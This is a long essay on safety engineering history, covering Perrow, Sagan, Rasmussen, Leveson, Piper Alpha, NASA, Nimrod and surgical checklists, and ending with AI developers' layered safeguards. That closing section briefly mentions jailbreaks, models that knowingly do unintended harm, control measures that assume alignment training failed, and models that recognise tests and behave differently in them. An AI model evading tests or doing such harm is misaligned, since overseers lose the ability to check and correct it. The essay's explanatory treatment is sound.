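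Fermi 1 is good evidence that a part added for safety can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The owners later decided that the cone and its sheets had no useful safety function and removed them. Fermi 1 is weaker evidence that such accidents are inevitable. Lochbaum argues that the designers could have avoided the meltdown by asking what would happen if a sheet came loose. The reactor was also not tightly coupled in the way Perrow's theory requires, because the staff had four months to find the cause of the unusual temperatures. In June, the sodium leaving some assemblies was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than elsewhere, and in August it was 40 to 47 per cent hotter. The staff suspected faulty thermometers and moved fuel around to check.

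Perrow did not think better management could solve the problem. Operators facing an unforeseen interaction need the freedom to improvise, but a tightly coupled system needs strict central control, and he doubted one organisation could provide both. He favoured abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, whose accidents could be catastrophic, but keeping chemical plants and air travel and trying to improve them.

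Normal accident theory is hard to test. Complexity and coupling have no agreed scale, so people can easily end up classifying a system only after it has had an accident. Since "normal" does not mean frequent, decades of safe operation do not refute the theory. Defenders can also say that any accident with an ordinary cause, such as poor maintenance, was not a normal accident. A bolder reading of the theory is that accidents become more common as designers add safety devices. Airliners are evidence against that reading, because they have gained many safety layers and become much more complex since the 1950s, yet they are also much safer.

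### Sagan and the extra guard

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear facilities. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan responded in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might make them less secure. A spare pump works the same way however many other pumps there are, but people change their behaviour when somebody else is doing the same job. Sagan described three ways this kind of redundancy can backfire.

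Adding guards to a security force can introduce a common-cause failure, because a single traitor can open a gate or disable the alarms, which may defeat the whole force. If one recruit in a thousand secretly works for terrorists, a force of five has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including a traitor, and a force of 50 has about a 5 per cent chance.

Sagan called the second problem social shirking, where each guard watches less carefully because the others are watching too. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. A manager with a large guard force might put off repairing a fence, just as a driver with better brakes might follow the car in front more closely.

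Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model, which Bunn examined in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). A lone guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. With two guards, each has a 60 per cent chance. If either can stop the attack alone, both fail 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the time, so the force succeeds 84 per cent of the time. With six guards, each guard's chance falls to zero.

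Bunn, a nuclear-security researcher at Harvard, changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. With that change, the collapse disappears. The table gives the chance that the whole force stops an attack.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard (Sagan) | Each loses 15 per cent per added guard (Bunn) | Each loses 5 per cent per added guard (Bunn) |
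|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the proportional version more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that a handful of guards is the limit. But there was no public data on how strong the effect is. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Since the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it can show that the effect would follow if they were true, but not that real guards behave this way.

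Extra guards might also make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expected a stronger force to be more willing to fight. A larger force can also apply a two-person rule, so that no traitor is ever alone with critical equipment. But Bunn added some dangers that Sagan had not mentioned. A plant that expands its force in a hurry may overwork its existing guards or vet new ones less carefully.

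Sagan wanted managers to consider how new guards would affect the people already there before assuming that hiring more would help. He did not recommend against hiring them. Bunn proposed measuring the effect of new guards in exercises where mock attackers try to break into a plant and both sides carry equipment similar to laser-tag guns. Such exercises probably understate shirking, because the guards know they are being tested.

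### Rasmussen and the invisible boundary

Jens Rasmussen designed control and safety systems at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory before accident records led him to study operators, then managers and regulators. His *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* compares an industrial plant with rush-hour traffic in Paris, where drivers survive because they see the effects of their mistakes immediately and can correct them. In a plant with several layers of protection, a worker who disables one usually sees no change in how the plant runs, and the fault may stay hidden for months. Rasmussen called this the "fallacy" of defence in depth.

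Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained why such faults accumulate. He pictured everyday work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second overloads the staff, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

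People feel the financial and workload boundaries every day, but the layers of protection hide the safety boundary from them. Where that boundary lies also depends on what other people have done. Skipping a check may be fatal only because another department has switched off its alarm. Eventually "a quite normal variation in somebody's behaviour" triggers an accident. Rasmussen thought that without it, another variation would probably have had the same effect later.

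He used the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Added equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. The company had moved it to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and the crew were under pressure to leave quickly. People in separate departments had made these decisions at different times, mostly to save time or money, and none of them could see the combined effect.

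Rasmussen doubted two common remedies, safety campaigns and extra safety margins. A campaign pushes people away from the boundary only while it continues. An extra margin may disappear as people adapt to it. He gave radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise recovering when they get close to it. He suggested an index of the plant's current level of safety and computer systems that would warn managers when a condition for safe operation no longer held.

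He also expected finding hidden faults quickly to help more than making them rarer. Suppose a plant has two layers, somebody accidentally disables each one once a year, and nobody notices for three months. Each layer is then out of action a quarter of the time. If the mistakes are unrelated, both layers are out for a sixteenth of the time, or about 23 days a year. Halving the number of mistakes reduces this to about six days, while finding each fault after a week instead reduces it to about three hours. The benefit is smaller if one budget cut disables both layers and the inspections.

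Bhopal fits Rasmussen's account closely, and he cites it along with Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. But a list of disasters leaves out the companies that faced the same pressures and kept their protections working, so it can't show how common the drift is or whether it is hard to stop. Some safety rules already counter the drift. INSAG-10 requires all the elements of defence to be available while a reactor is producing power, layer of protection analysis credits only auditable layers, and the FAA makes inspections for certain hidden failures mandatory. Rasmussen's argument is a reason to enforce such rules, especially when the plant seems to be running well.

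### Leveson and accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, builds on Rasmussen's work but applies it to technical design as well as to organisations. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England that Kletz had reported. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told to make the computer respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all its controls as they were. One day, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so it left the water flowing at a low rate. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve.

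The software and the other parts all worked as specified, so making them more reliable would not have helped. The danger came from a sensible-looking rule taking effect at an unlucky moment. Leveson objects to the usual view of accidents as chains of failures because it encourages engineers to prevent each failure or put a barrier after it, and in this case there was no failure to prevent.

She treats safety as a problem of control instead. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or a management team, uses feedback to estimate the current state of a process and acts on that estimate. The process is safe only if these actions keep it within certain constraints. In the English reactor, one constraint was that catalyst must never be present without enough cooling water, but nobody had written this into the software's instructions. Other accidents happen because feedback is missing or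 late, or because two controllers work against each other.

Redundancy does little to protect against such errors and can add new ones. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that had two versions of its control software, in case one was faulty. All the software problems in its flight tests came from the part that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. Such arrangements need not fail, since the Airbus A320 also uses software from separate teams and has a better record. But the NASA aircraft shows that the mechanism for switching between backups needs as much scrutiny as the backups.

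Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) gives a more recent example from a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. In 2014, operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. When the liquid in a nearby vessel rose too high, an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

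According to Leveson, the protective devices at Moerdijk worked as designed. The operators and designers had believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. Under the rules of layer of protection analysis, the flare line should not have counted as an independent layer in this scenario, because another safeguard could close it. But an analyst would have applied the rule only after realising that liquid and gas might build up at the same time, and everybody thought the reaction was impossible.

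Leveson developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such interactions in advance. A team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. It then draws the controllers, including managers and regulators, and the feedback between them. For each control action, the team asks when taking it or failing to take it would be dangerous, then works out how that could happen.

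The best comparison Leveson cites took place at a fertiliser plant. An experienced team had examined a system for removing carbon dioxide with HAZOP, the process industry's standard method, which looks for deviations from normal conditions, such as too little flow. The team recommended 436 actions but did not notice that a valve function was missing, which later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which did not know about the fire, used STPA and anticipated the fire's causes with less than half the people and time. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one system at one plant, and Leveson acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

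Leveson's approach makes it harder to decide how much protection is enough. She defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures. This avoids inventing a failure rate for software, which does not wear out like a valve, but it gives no frequency to compare with a target such as one catastrophe in a billion flight hours. A company could use STPA to find what might go wrong and still need another method to choose between two ways of fixing it.

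### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied what organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents had in common. Their examples included aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features this research identified. Leaders put safety first, staff train continuously and learn from near misses, and the people closest to a danger have the authority to respond. The list also includes redundancy, in the form of several independent channels for communicating and making decisions.

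This contradicts Perrow by counting redundancy as a source of safety and by suggesting that one organisation can combine central control with local initiative. Aircraft carrier crews, for example, follow strict routines, but even a junior member of the deck crew can stop a landing that looks unsafe.

The research has a weakness much like Rasmussen's, because it began with organisations that had succeeded. Others may have had the same features and failed. Navies and air traffic controllers don't compete for customers, so they may face less of the cost pressure that Rasmussen described. A good record also does not guarantee that an organisation will stay reliable. The Berkeley group used air traffic control as one of its models, yet before the 2025 collision near Washington, the FAA did not act on years of evidence that helicopters and airliners were passing too close together.

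Saleh, Marais and colleagues (2010) found in *Highlights from the literature on accident causation and system safety* that both Perrow's theory and the research on reliable organisations paid too little attention to technical design. They thought risk calculation and defence in depth supplied part of what was missing, and that treating safety as a control problem was a promising foundation for further work.

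Most of the critics want better layers, not fewer. Rasmussen called defence in depth a fallacy "unless special management precautions are taken". Leveson writes that her method extends the older assumptions about accidents rather than discarding them, so engineers would still have to guard against broken valves. Sagan's warning does not rule out hiring more guards. Only Perrow would give up some technologies altogether. His position resembles Kletz's advice to remove a hazard before trying to protect people from it, but Kletz thought that engineers could often find a safer way to make the same product, whereas Perrow saw no acceptable way to run a nuclear power plant.

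## How methods moved between industries and what was lost

Other industries borrowed many of the methods that nuclear, chemical and aviation engineers developed. They usually took the part that was easiest to transfer, such as a diagram, a number, a document or a list. It was harder to copy the organisation that had made it useful, including trained staff, failure records and sceptical regulators.

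### The Swiss cheese model

In the early 1970s the British psychologist James Reason was making tea when his cat began howling for food, and he put a spoonful of cat food into the teapot. He noticed that the mistake was not random, because the two tasks were similar and he was doing them at the same time. He began collecting and classifying everyday slips. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how this work led to the Swiss cheese model, the best-known picture in safety engineering.

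Reason's link to nuclear power was John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer he met in 1981 at a conference prompted by the Three Mile Island accident. In 1987, while the two were in a pub discussing how an organisation ought to work, Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. The planes came from defence in depth, but Wreathall and Reason extended the idea from equipment to people. In the version Reason published in 1990, the first planes stood for senior decision-makers and line managers, and only the last stood for the plant's defences. The holes included latent failures, which Reason compared to germs present in a body before it falls ill.

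Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s, and a 1995 book on aviation made some use of it. In 2000 Reason wrote about error for the *British Medical Journal*. Since doctors knew less about the subject than pilots or nuclear engineers, he gave them the simplified drawing that most people know, with slices of cheese for barriers and an arrow passing through the holes.

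The simplified medical drawing of Reason's Swiss cheese model left out some of the most useful parts. A 1993 version had a direct path from management decisions to the defences, because Reason had learned from accident reports that managers could weaken defences without any mistake by an operator. One budget cut could therefore open holes in several slices. A 1995 version had arrows in both directions to represent feedback. The medical drawing had neither the path nor the arrows, and it did not distinguish latent failures from mistakes made at the time of the accident.

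Critics have mostly attacked the simplified drawing. Leveson, in a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, objected that it assumes the barriers are independent and that chance partly decides whether the holes line up. Others complained that the holes stay still. Safeguard's *Pure Reason* says Reason once added a mouse nibbling at a layer, but concludes that the picture still could not show how defences erode. A more practical complaint was that the model gave investigators no definition of a hole. Two American aviation psychologists, Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, developed a detailed classification of errors to fill this gap.

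Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics ignore Reason's other versions, and that a model that includes senior managers does consider the whole system. They also point to commercial motives. Reason and Wreathall ran a consultancy with clients such as British Airways, and rivals with new models to sell had an incentive to call the old one obsolete. Reason said that no experiment could refute the model and that he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense. These replies defend Reason fairly, but they defend the drawing less well, because few people who use it have seen the 1993 version.

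There is little evidence that the Swiss cheese model has improved safety. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it by citing its wide use and how easily people in different jobs can discuss it. But they also describe a 2005 survey by Thomas Perneger, which found that even health professionals who were comfortable with the model disagreed about what it meant. Most knew that a slice was a barrier and a hole was a failure, but only about half understood that the arrow led to an accident. Most thought that fixing a hole would improve safety, but few thought that adding a barrier would.

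The model did help shift attention from the person who made the last mistake to the conditions around them, but this shift can go too far. Reason wrote in 1997 that investigators might be looking for causes too remote from the accident, and a group of transport-safety specialists later warned of a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders".

### Risk calculation at Canvey Island

Risk calculation reached the British chemical industry through a planning dispute. About 30,000 people lived near oil and gas installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary east of London, and companies had permission to build two more refineries. The local MP told Parliament in August 1978 how residents had fought the plans (Hansard, 1978). A public inquiry in 1975 recommended withdrawing permission for one refinery and asked for an expert study of all the risks together. The MP complained that the study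 gave the government an excuse to do nothing until it was finished.

Ministers requested the Canvey study in 1976, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published it on 20 June 1978 (Hansard, 1978). HSE drew on specialists from the UK Atomic Energy Authority who had experience estimating reactor risk. The Reactor Safety Study had treated two reactors as typical of the rest, but Canvey had several companies handling different materials, including liquefied gas, ammonia and hydrogen fluoride. An accident at one site might also start another next door.

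According to Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock* (1979), HSE concluded that no existing plant needed to close if the companies made the recommended improvements. HSE also had no safety objection to the new developments, because design changes would remove most of the added risk. The study thus gave the companies specific hazards to reduce, which a general argument about whether refineries belonged near houses would not have done.

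It is harder to say whether the numbers were right. A minister told Parliament in July 1978 that much of the remaining uncertainty concerned hazards the firms still had to assess thoroughly (Hansard, 1978). A second study in 1981 gave much lower risks, partly because the plants had improved and partly because more realistic assumptions had replaced cautious ones. The fall in the estimates therefore overstates how much safer the residents had become. Nobody can check such estimates against the island's record, because the accidents are too rare.

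The calculation also did not settle the political question residents had wanted answered, which was whether the government should allow another refinery at all. An estimate of the risk could inform that decision, but someone still had to judge how much risk the people of Canvey should bear for the benefit of others.

### NASA rejects risk calculation, then adopts it

NASA tried risk calculation before the nuclear industry made it famous. Early in the Apollo programme, analysts estimated the chance that a Moon mission would succeed. They used deliberately pessimistic failure rates for each part, and the resulting estimate was so low that managers stopped trusting the method. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, blame this misuse of cautious figures for NASA's rejection of the method. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake,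 terminating risk analysis*, a NASA paper, instead attributes the rejection to the agency's wish to avoid alarming the public.

NASA listed every part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. Such a list identifies single points of failure, as the single-failure rule does in aviation, but it doesn't show how likely each failure is. Two parts that back each other up can be more dangerous than one part without a backup if the two backup parts are unreliable and tend to fail together.

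NASA required analysts to use its experts' opinions as data in the few calculations it commissioned before 1986, so the results reflected the agency's own confidence. Without doing a formal analysis, those experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight. On 28 January 1986 a booster joint failed during the launch of *Challenger*, the shuttle programme's 25th flight, and all seven astronauts died.

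| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle per flight |
|---|---|
| Management's belief before *Challenger*, according to the NASA paper | 1 in 100,000 |
| Risk studies before *Challenger*, based on NASA's expert opinions | About 1 in several thousand |
| Study for the Galileo launch, 1989 (ascent only) | 1 in 78 (median) |
| First study of all phases of a flight, 1995 | Between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230 |
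| Actual record, 1981 to 2011 | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

Accounts of the official figure differ. In the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, the shuttle's director of operations said NASA's earlier estimate had been 1 in 10,000. On either figure, a loss in the first 25 flights would have been very surprising. At 1 in 78 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in those 25 flights was about 28 per cent.

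After the accident, a presidential commission and a panel of the National Research Council pressed NASA to assess risk more rigorously. The panel's report, *Risk Assessment and Risk Management*, said NASA should accept risks based as far as possible on "rationally derived criteria". NASA first responded by reviewing its list of critical items. The list grew from 2,369 items to 4,686, which did little to help NASA decide what to fix first.

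Some NASA engineers still resisted calculating risks because it was expensive and relied on judgement where data were scarce. But the Galileo spacecraft carried plutonium, so NASA had to commission an independent risk study before it could launch. The first study to cover a whole flight, in 1995, used event trees, fault trees and other techniques developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

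These pilot studies gave NASA information that its lists had not. One study, of the shuttle's auxiliary power units, found that adding a backup unit might not make the shuttle safer, because each unit could leak hydrazine, a fuel that can burn or explode. The studies also found that parts outside the most critical category could contribute up to 30 per cent of the risk.

In the early 1990s, Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck studied the tiles that protected the shuttle's underside from heat during re-entry. They found that 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for 85 per cent of the risk from tile failure, so inspectors could concentrate on those. Part of the risk came from insulation that broke off the external fuel tank and hit the tiles. Different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles, and nobody had connected the insulation to the tile damage until a chemical analysis of the hole left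 by a missing tile.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of foam insulation from the external tank had struck the front edge of its left wing during launch. The tile study had identified the source of the debris and the organisational gap, although it had not predicted this exact accident, because the foam hit a carbon panel rather than a tile. NASA had not acted strongly enough on the study's findings.

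Paté-Cornell and Dillon also warned in 2001 that NASA was dividing the risk analysis between two centres that used different rules. The centres' shared software could not yet handle common-cause failures properly, and the analysts mostly assumed that astronauts made no mistakes. NASA had borrowed the nuclear industry's trees without the overall model that connects them. It issued formal procedures for probabilistic risk assessment in July 2004, almost thirty years after the Reactor Safety Study (NASA, 2004).

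### The safety case after Piper Alpha

A safety case is a document in which the operator of a dangerous plant argues, with evidence, that it has identified the hazards and controls them adequately. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a regulator writes detailed rules and inspectors check that the operator follows them. British nuclear sites already used safety cases, and large chemical plants had been submitting similar reports since the 1980s.

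The offshore oil industry adopted the method after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Gas condensate had leaked from a pump that workers restarted after maintenance. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, later said that the operator had relied on emergency shutdown valves and a limited water-spray system, and that the first explosion wrecked both. The Press and Journal quotes him as saying that the operator had no systematic assessment of its hazards, only "a qualitative opinion".

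Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp write in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* that existing rules had encouraged companies to do no more than the rules required. The first of Cullen's 106 recommendations was that each installation should have a safety case. Cullen also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to HSE. From the end of November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

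The offshore industry adopted risk calculation along with the safety case. Pape (1992), an HSE official, describes in *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* how Cullen's recommendations on calculated risk became regulations and guidance. Mansfield (1992) suggested that differences in working practices and safety culture between platforms and chemical works could matter just as much as the obvious physical differences, because safety offshore depended so heavily on people.

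HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) compared the calculated risk at 13 installations before and after the improvements set out in their safety cases. The expected number of deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70 per cent. But these were the companies' own calculations, and three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. HSE acknowledged that other rules, new technology and the shock of the disaster had probably contributed too.

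Managers' accounts were also mixed. Of 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. Many complained about paperwork, and some doubted the risk calculations, which companies often left to outside contractors. More than a fifth of the offshore workers surveyed thought HSE wrote the safety cases, which suggests that the documents had not reached everyone whose work they described.

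Acheampong and colleagues studied whether safety cases reduced leaks of oil and gas. After allowing for the age, type and location of the installations, they found that leaks fell by 3.2 per cent a year between 1995 and 2011, or about 40 per cent over the 16 years. However, the data begin after the regulations took effect, so the study could not compare leaks before and after. When the researchers also allowed for the oil price, the trend was no longer statistically significant. The estimated fall was 0.8 per cent a year in one version of the model and about 5 per cent in another, though the second estimate was too uncertain to rely on. The oil price rose over much of the period, so its effect is hard to separate from a trend over time. The results are consistent with safety cases having reduced leaks, but don't show that they did.

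HSE's power to refuse a safety case probably mattered. By March 1995 its assessors had raised 13 issues that companies had to resolve before HSE would accept their cases, and 575 that might prevent acceptance. Companies responded with changes such as new equipment and better fire protection for escape routes. HSE thought the prospect of this scrutiny might have influenced companies as much as the scrutiny itself.

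### Nimrod and paper safety

The British armed forces also used safety cases, and the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod showed how little protection a bad one could provide. On 2 September 2006 the reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. The danger came from design decisions made decades earlier, and that part of the aircraft had no system to put out a fire.

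The Nimrod's safety case should have revealed the danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, finished it in 2005 after nearly four years, at a cost of more than £400,000, according to passages of the Haddon-Cave review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave reported in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* that BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and the hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups.

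Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that officials accepted the supposedly complete Nimrod safety case at a slide presentation. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's base had taken no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. Military safety cases were generally long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They were written to show that the equipment was safe rather than to find out how it might be unsafe. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the process but did not assess whether the argument was sound.

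Cullen had already heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases during the inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove, in London. One inspector told him that cases written by outside consultants were "completely ineffective".

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed forces to write shorter ones themselves, with help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. Leveson has been more sceptical of the approach, and suggested that companies favour this kind of regulation because it suits them. Wilkinson replied that writing a safety case was neither cheap nor easy, and that it made companies take more responsibility. HSE's estimate that offshore companies would spend between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995 supports him on cost. But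 an expensive safety case can still be wrong, as the Nimrod's was.

In 2018, thirty years after Piper Alpha, the consultants Thompson and Taylor were still asking whether offshore safety cases had outlived their usefulness, in a conference paper titled *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* The comparison with Nimrod suggests that a safety case works best when the people who run the equipment help to write it and someone with the power to stop operations looks for its faults.

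### Checklists and crew training in surgery

American pilots began to use written checklists after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because the crew had left its control surfaces locked. Surgeons adopted the idea much later. Atul Gawande, a surgeon in Boston, led a World Health Organization team that drew on aviation practice to produce a 19-item surgical checklist. Operating theatre staff pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves by name, check that the patient has had any antibiotics needed, and count the sponges and instruments.

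Haynes and colleagues tested the surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world and published the results in 2009 as *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. These are very large effects for such a simple change. The study had no comparison hospitals, though, so other improvements during the same months could explain part of the change. Staff also knew that researchers were watching them, which could have affected how they worked.

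Ontario then provided a much larger test. Nearly all its hospitals adopted a checklist within about two years, and from July 2010 the province required them to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach and colleagues, in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate was 0.71 per cent before and 0.65 per cent after, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The complication rate hardly changed, going from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

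The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The range of uncertainty included a reduction of up to a fifth in the odds of death, which would be worth having, but excluded a reduction close to the halving seen in the first study.

One explanation is that Ontario's patients had less to gain. In the first study, deaths fell from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent at the four hospitals in poorer countries, but only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent at the four in richer ones, where there were too few deaths to be sure of any fall. Another explanation is that Ontario's compliance figures didn't show whether teams used the checklist properly. Hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but Lucian Leape, a specialist in patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the study that many teams had probably not done so. A nurse can tick every box without the surgeon taking part. Three months may also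 have been too short for teams to change how they worked.

A trial in two Norwegian hospitals supports the view that the checklist can work in a rich country. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical specialties in random order, and the complication rate fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. The random order makes it less likely that some other change caused the improvement, but the trial covered only two hospitals.

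Besides using checklists, pilots train together in simulators, and examiners regularly watch them work. Anaesthetists at Stanford adapted the airlines' crew resource management for simulated operations around 1990, and the US Veterans Health Administration later used it across its hospitals. Neily and colleagues (2010) described how each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses could train together. Coaches followed up for a year as the teams introduced briefings guided by checklists.

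Surgical deaths fell by 18 per cent at the 74 hospitals that had completed the training and by 7 per cent at 34 that had not. The hospitals did not join in random order, so the trained ones may have differed in other ways. But deaths fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme, as one would expect if the training helped. The Veterans programme took far more time than sending out a form, and part of it went on persuading senior surgeons to let a nurse interrupt them.

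## How AI developers adopted layered protection, and who disputes the comparison

AI developers have borrowed defence in depth from several industries at once. Like earlier borrowers, they began with the parts that are easiest to copy, the phrase and the list of layers. In August 2024, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* proposed the approach for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), drawing on both reactor safety and cybersecurity. The paper described a 1961 accident in which an American aircraft released two nuclear bombs and one began its detonation process.

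The following year, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that no single measure was likely to make AI safe. It said it drew on the layered approaches of aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, and wanted to arrange its defences so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". The document does not specify how reliable each defence has to be or how many are enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the document was strong given its assumptions, but disputed several of them in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*.

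Google DeepMind's plan is more specific about what the layers are for. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They separate misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, from misalignment, in which the model knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. They combine training with monitoring and restricted access to prevent misuse, and call the combination "defense in depth". They have two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that does not pursue harmful goals. The second is to assume that this training has failed and limit what the model can do, which is similar to the structuralist approach at the NRC.

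Governments' scientific advisers have backed the principle with reservations. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition of an assessment by experts from some thirty countries, recommended independent, overlapping layers but said they were unlikely to be enough on their own. A November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), explained that developers combine safeguards because each technique has limits. The series has since compared the approach to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together cut infections substantially although none works every time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that developers need several techniques because no known one is safe enough alone. This argument supports using layers, but it does not show that the available ones are enough when combined, particularly if they share weaknesses.

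### Seven layers at OpenAI

OpenAI is a useful example because it has published a good deal about its safeguards and some of their failures. Its protections and those of its competitors fall roughly into seven layers.

The earliest layer of protection is the choice of training data. A developer can leave out, say, instructions for making a virus more contagious. This is the nearest thing in AI to Kletz's inherently safer design, and it belongs at Level 1 of the nuclear scheme. OpenAI's 2025 statement does not include it among the company's layers. Choosing what to leave out is hard, because vaccine researchers need much of the same biology, and a capable model may work out what is missing or look it up. Removing a dangerous ability after training would also reduce the hazard, but Shah and colleagues report that researchers have not found a reliable method.

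Training for safe behaviour is also at Level 1. OpenAI trains its models to respect basic safety values, follow instructions, handle conflicting instructions from different people, and resist "jailbreaks", which are requests worded to trick a model into ignoring its training. An AI developer can train a model until it behaves well in tests, but has no way to calculate how far the model is from behaving badly that is comparable to how a reactor designer can choose steel of known strength and work out the safety margin.

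Testing a model before release resembles checking a new plant before it starts up, so it too belongs mostly at Level 1. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards. A model that reaches "Critical" could open new routes, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until its safeguards meet a higher standard. OpenAI uses the word "critical" on its *Research and releases* page to describe the cybersecurity capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model.

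Testers also try to defeat the safeguards. Shah and colleagues suggest giving them extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may try harder than the testers do. Testing protects people only if the company acts on the results. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so around the start of October 2026, when it shelved an Astra launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests. A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

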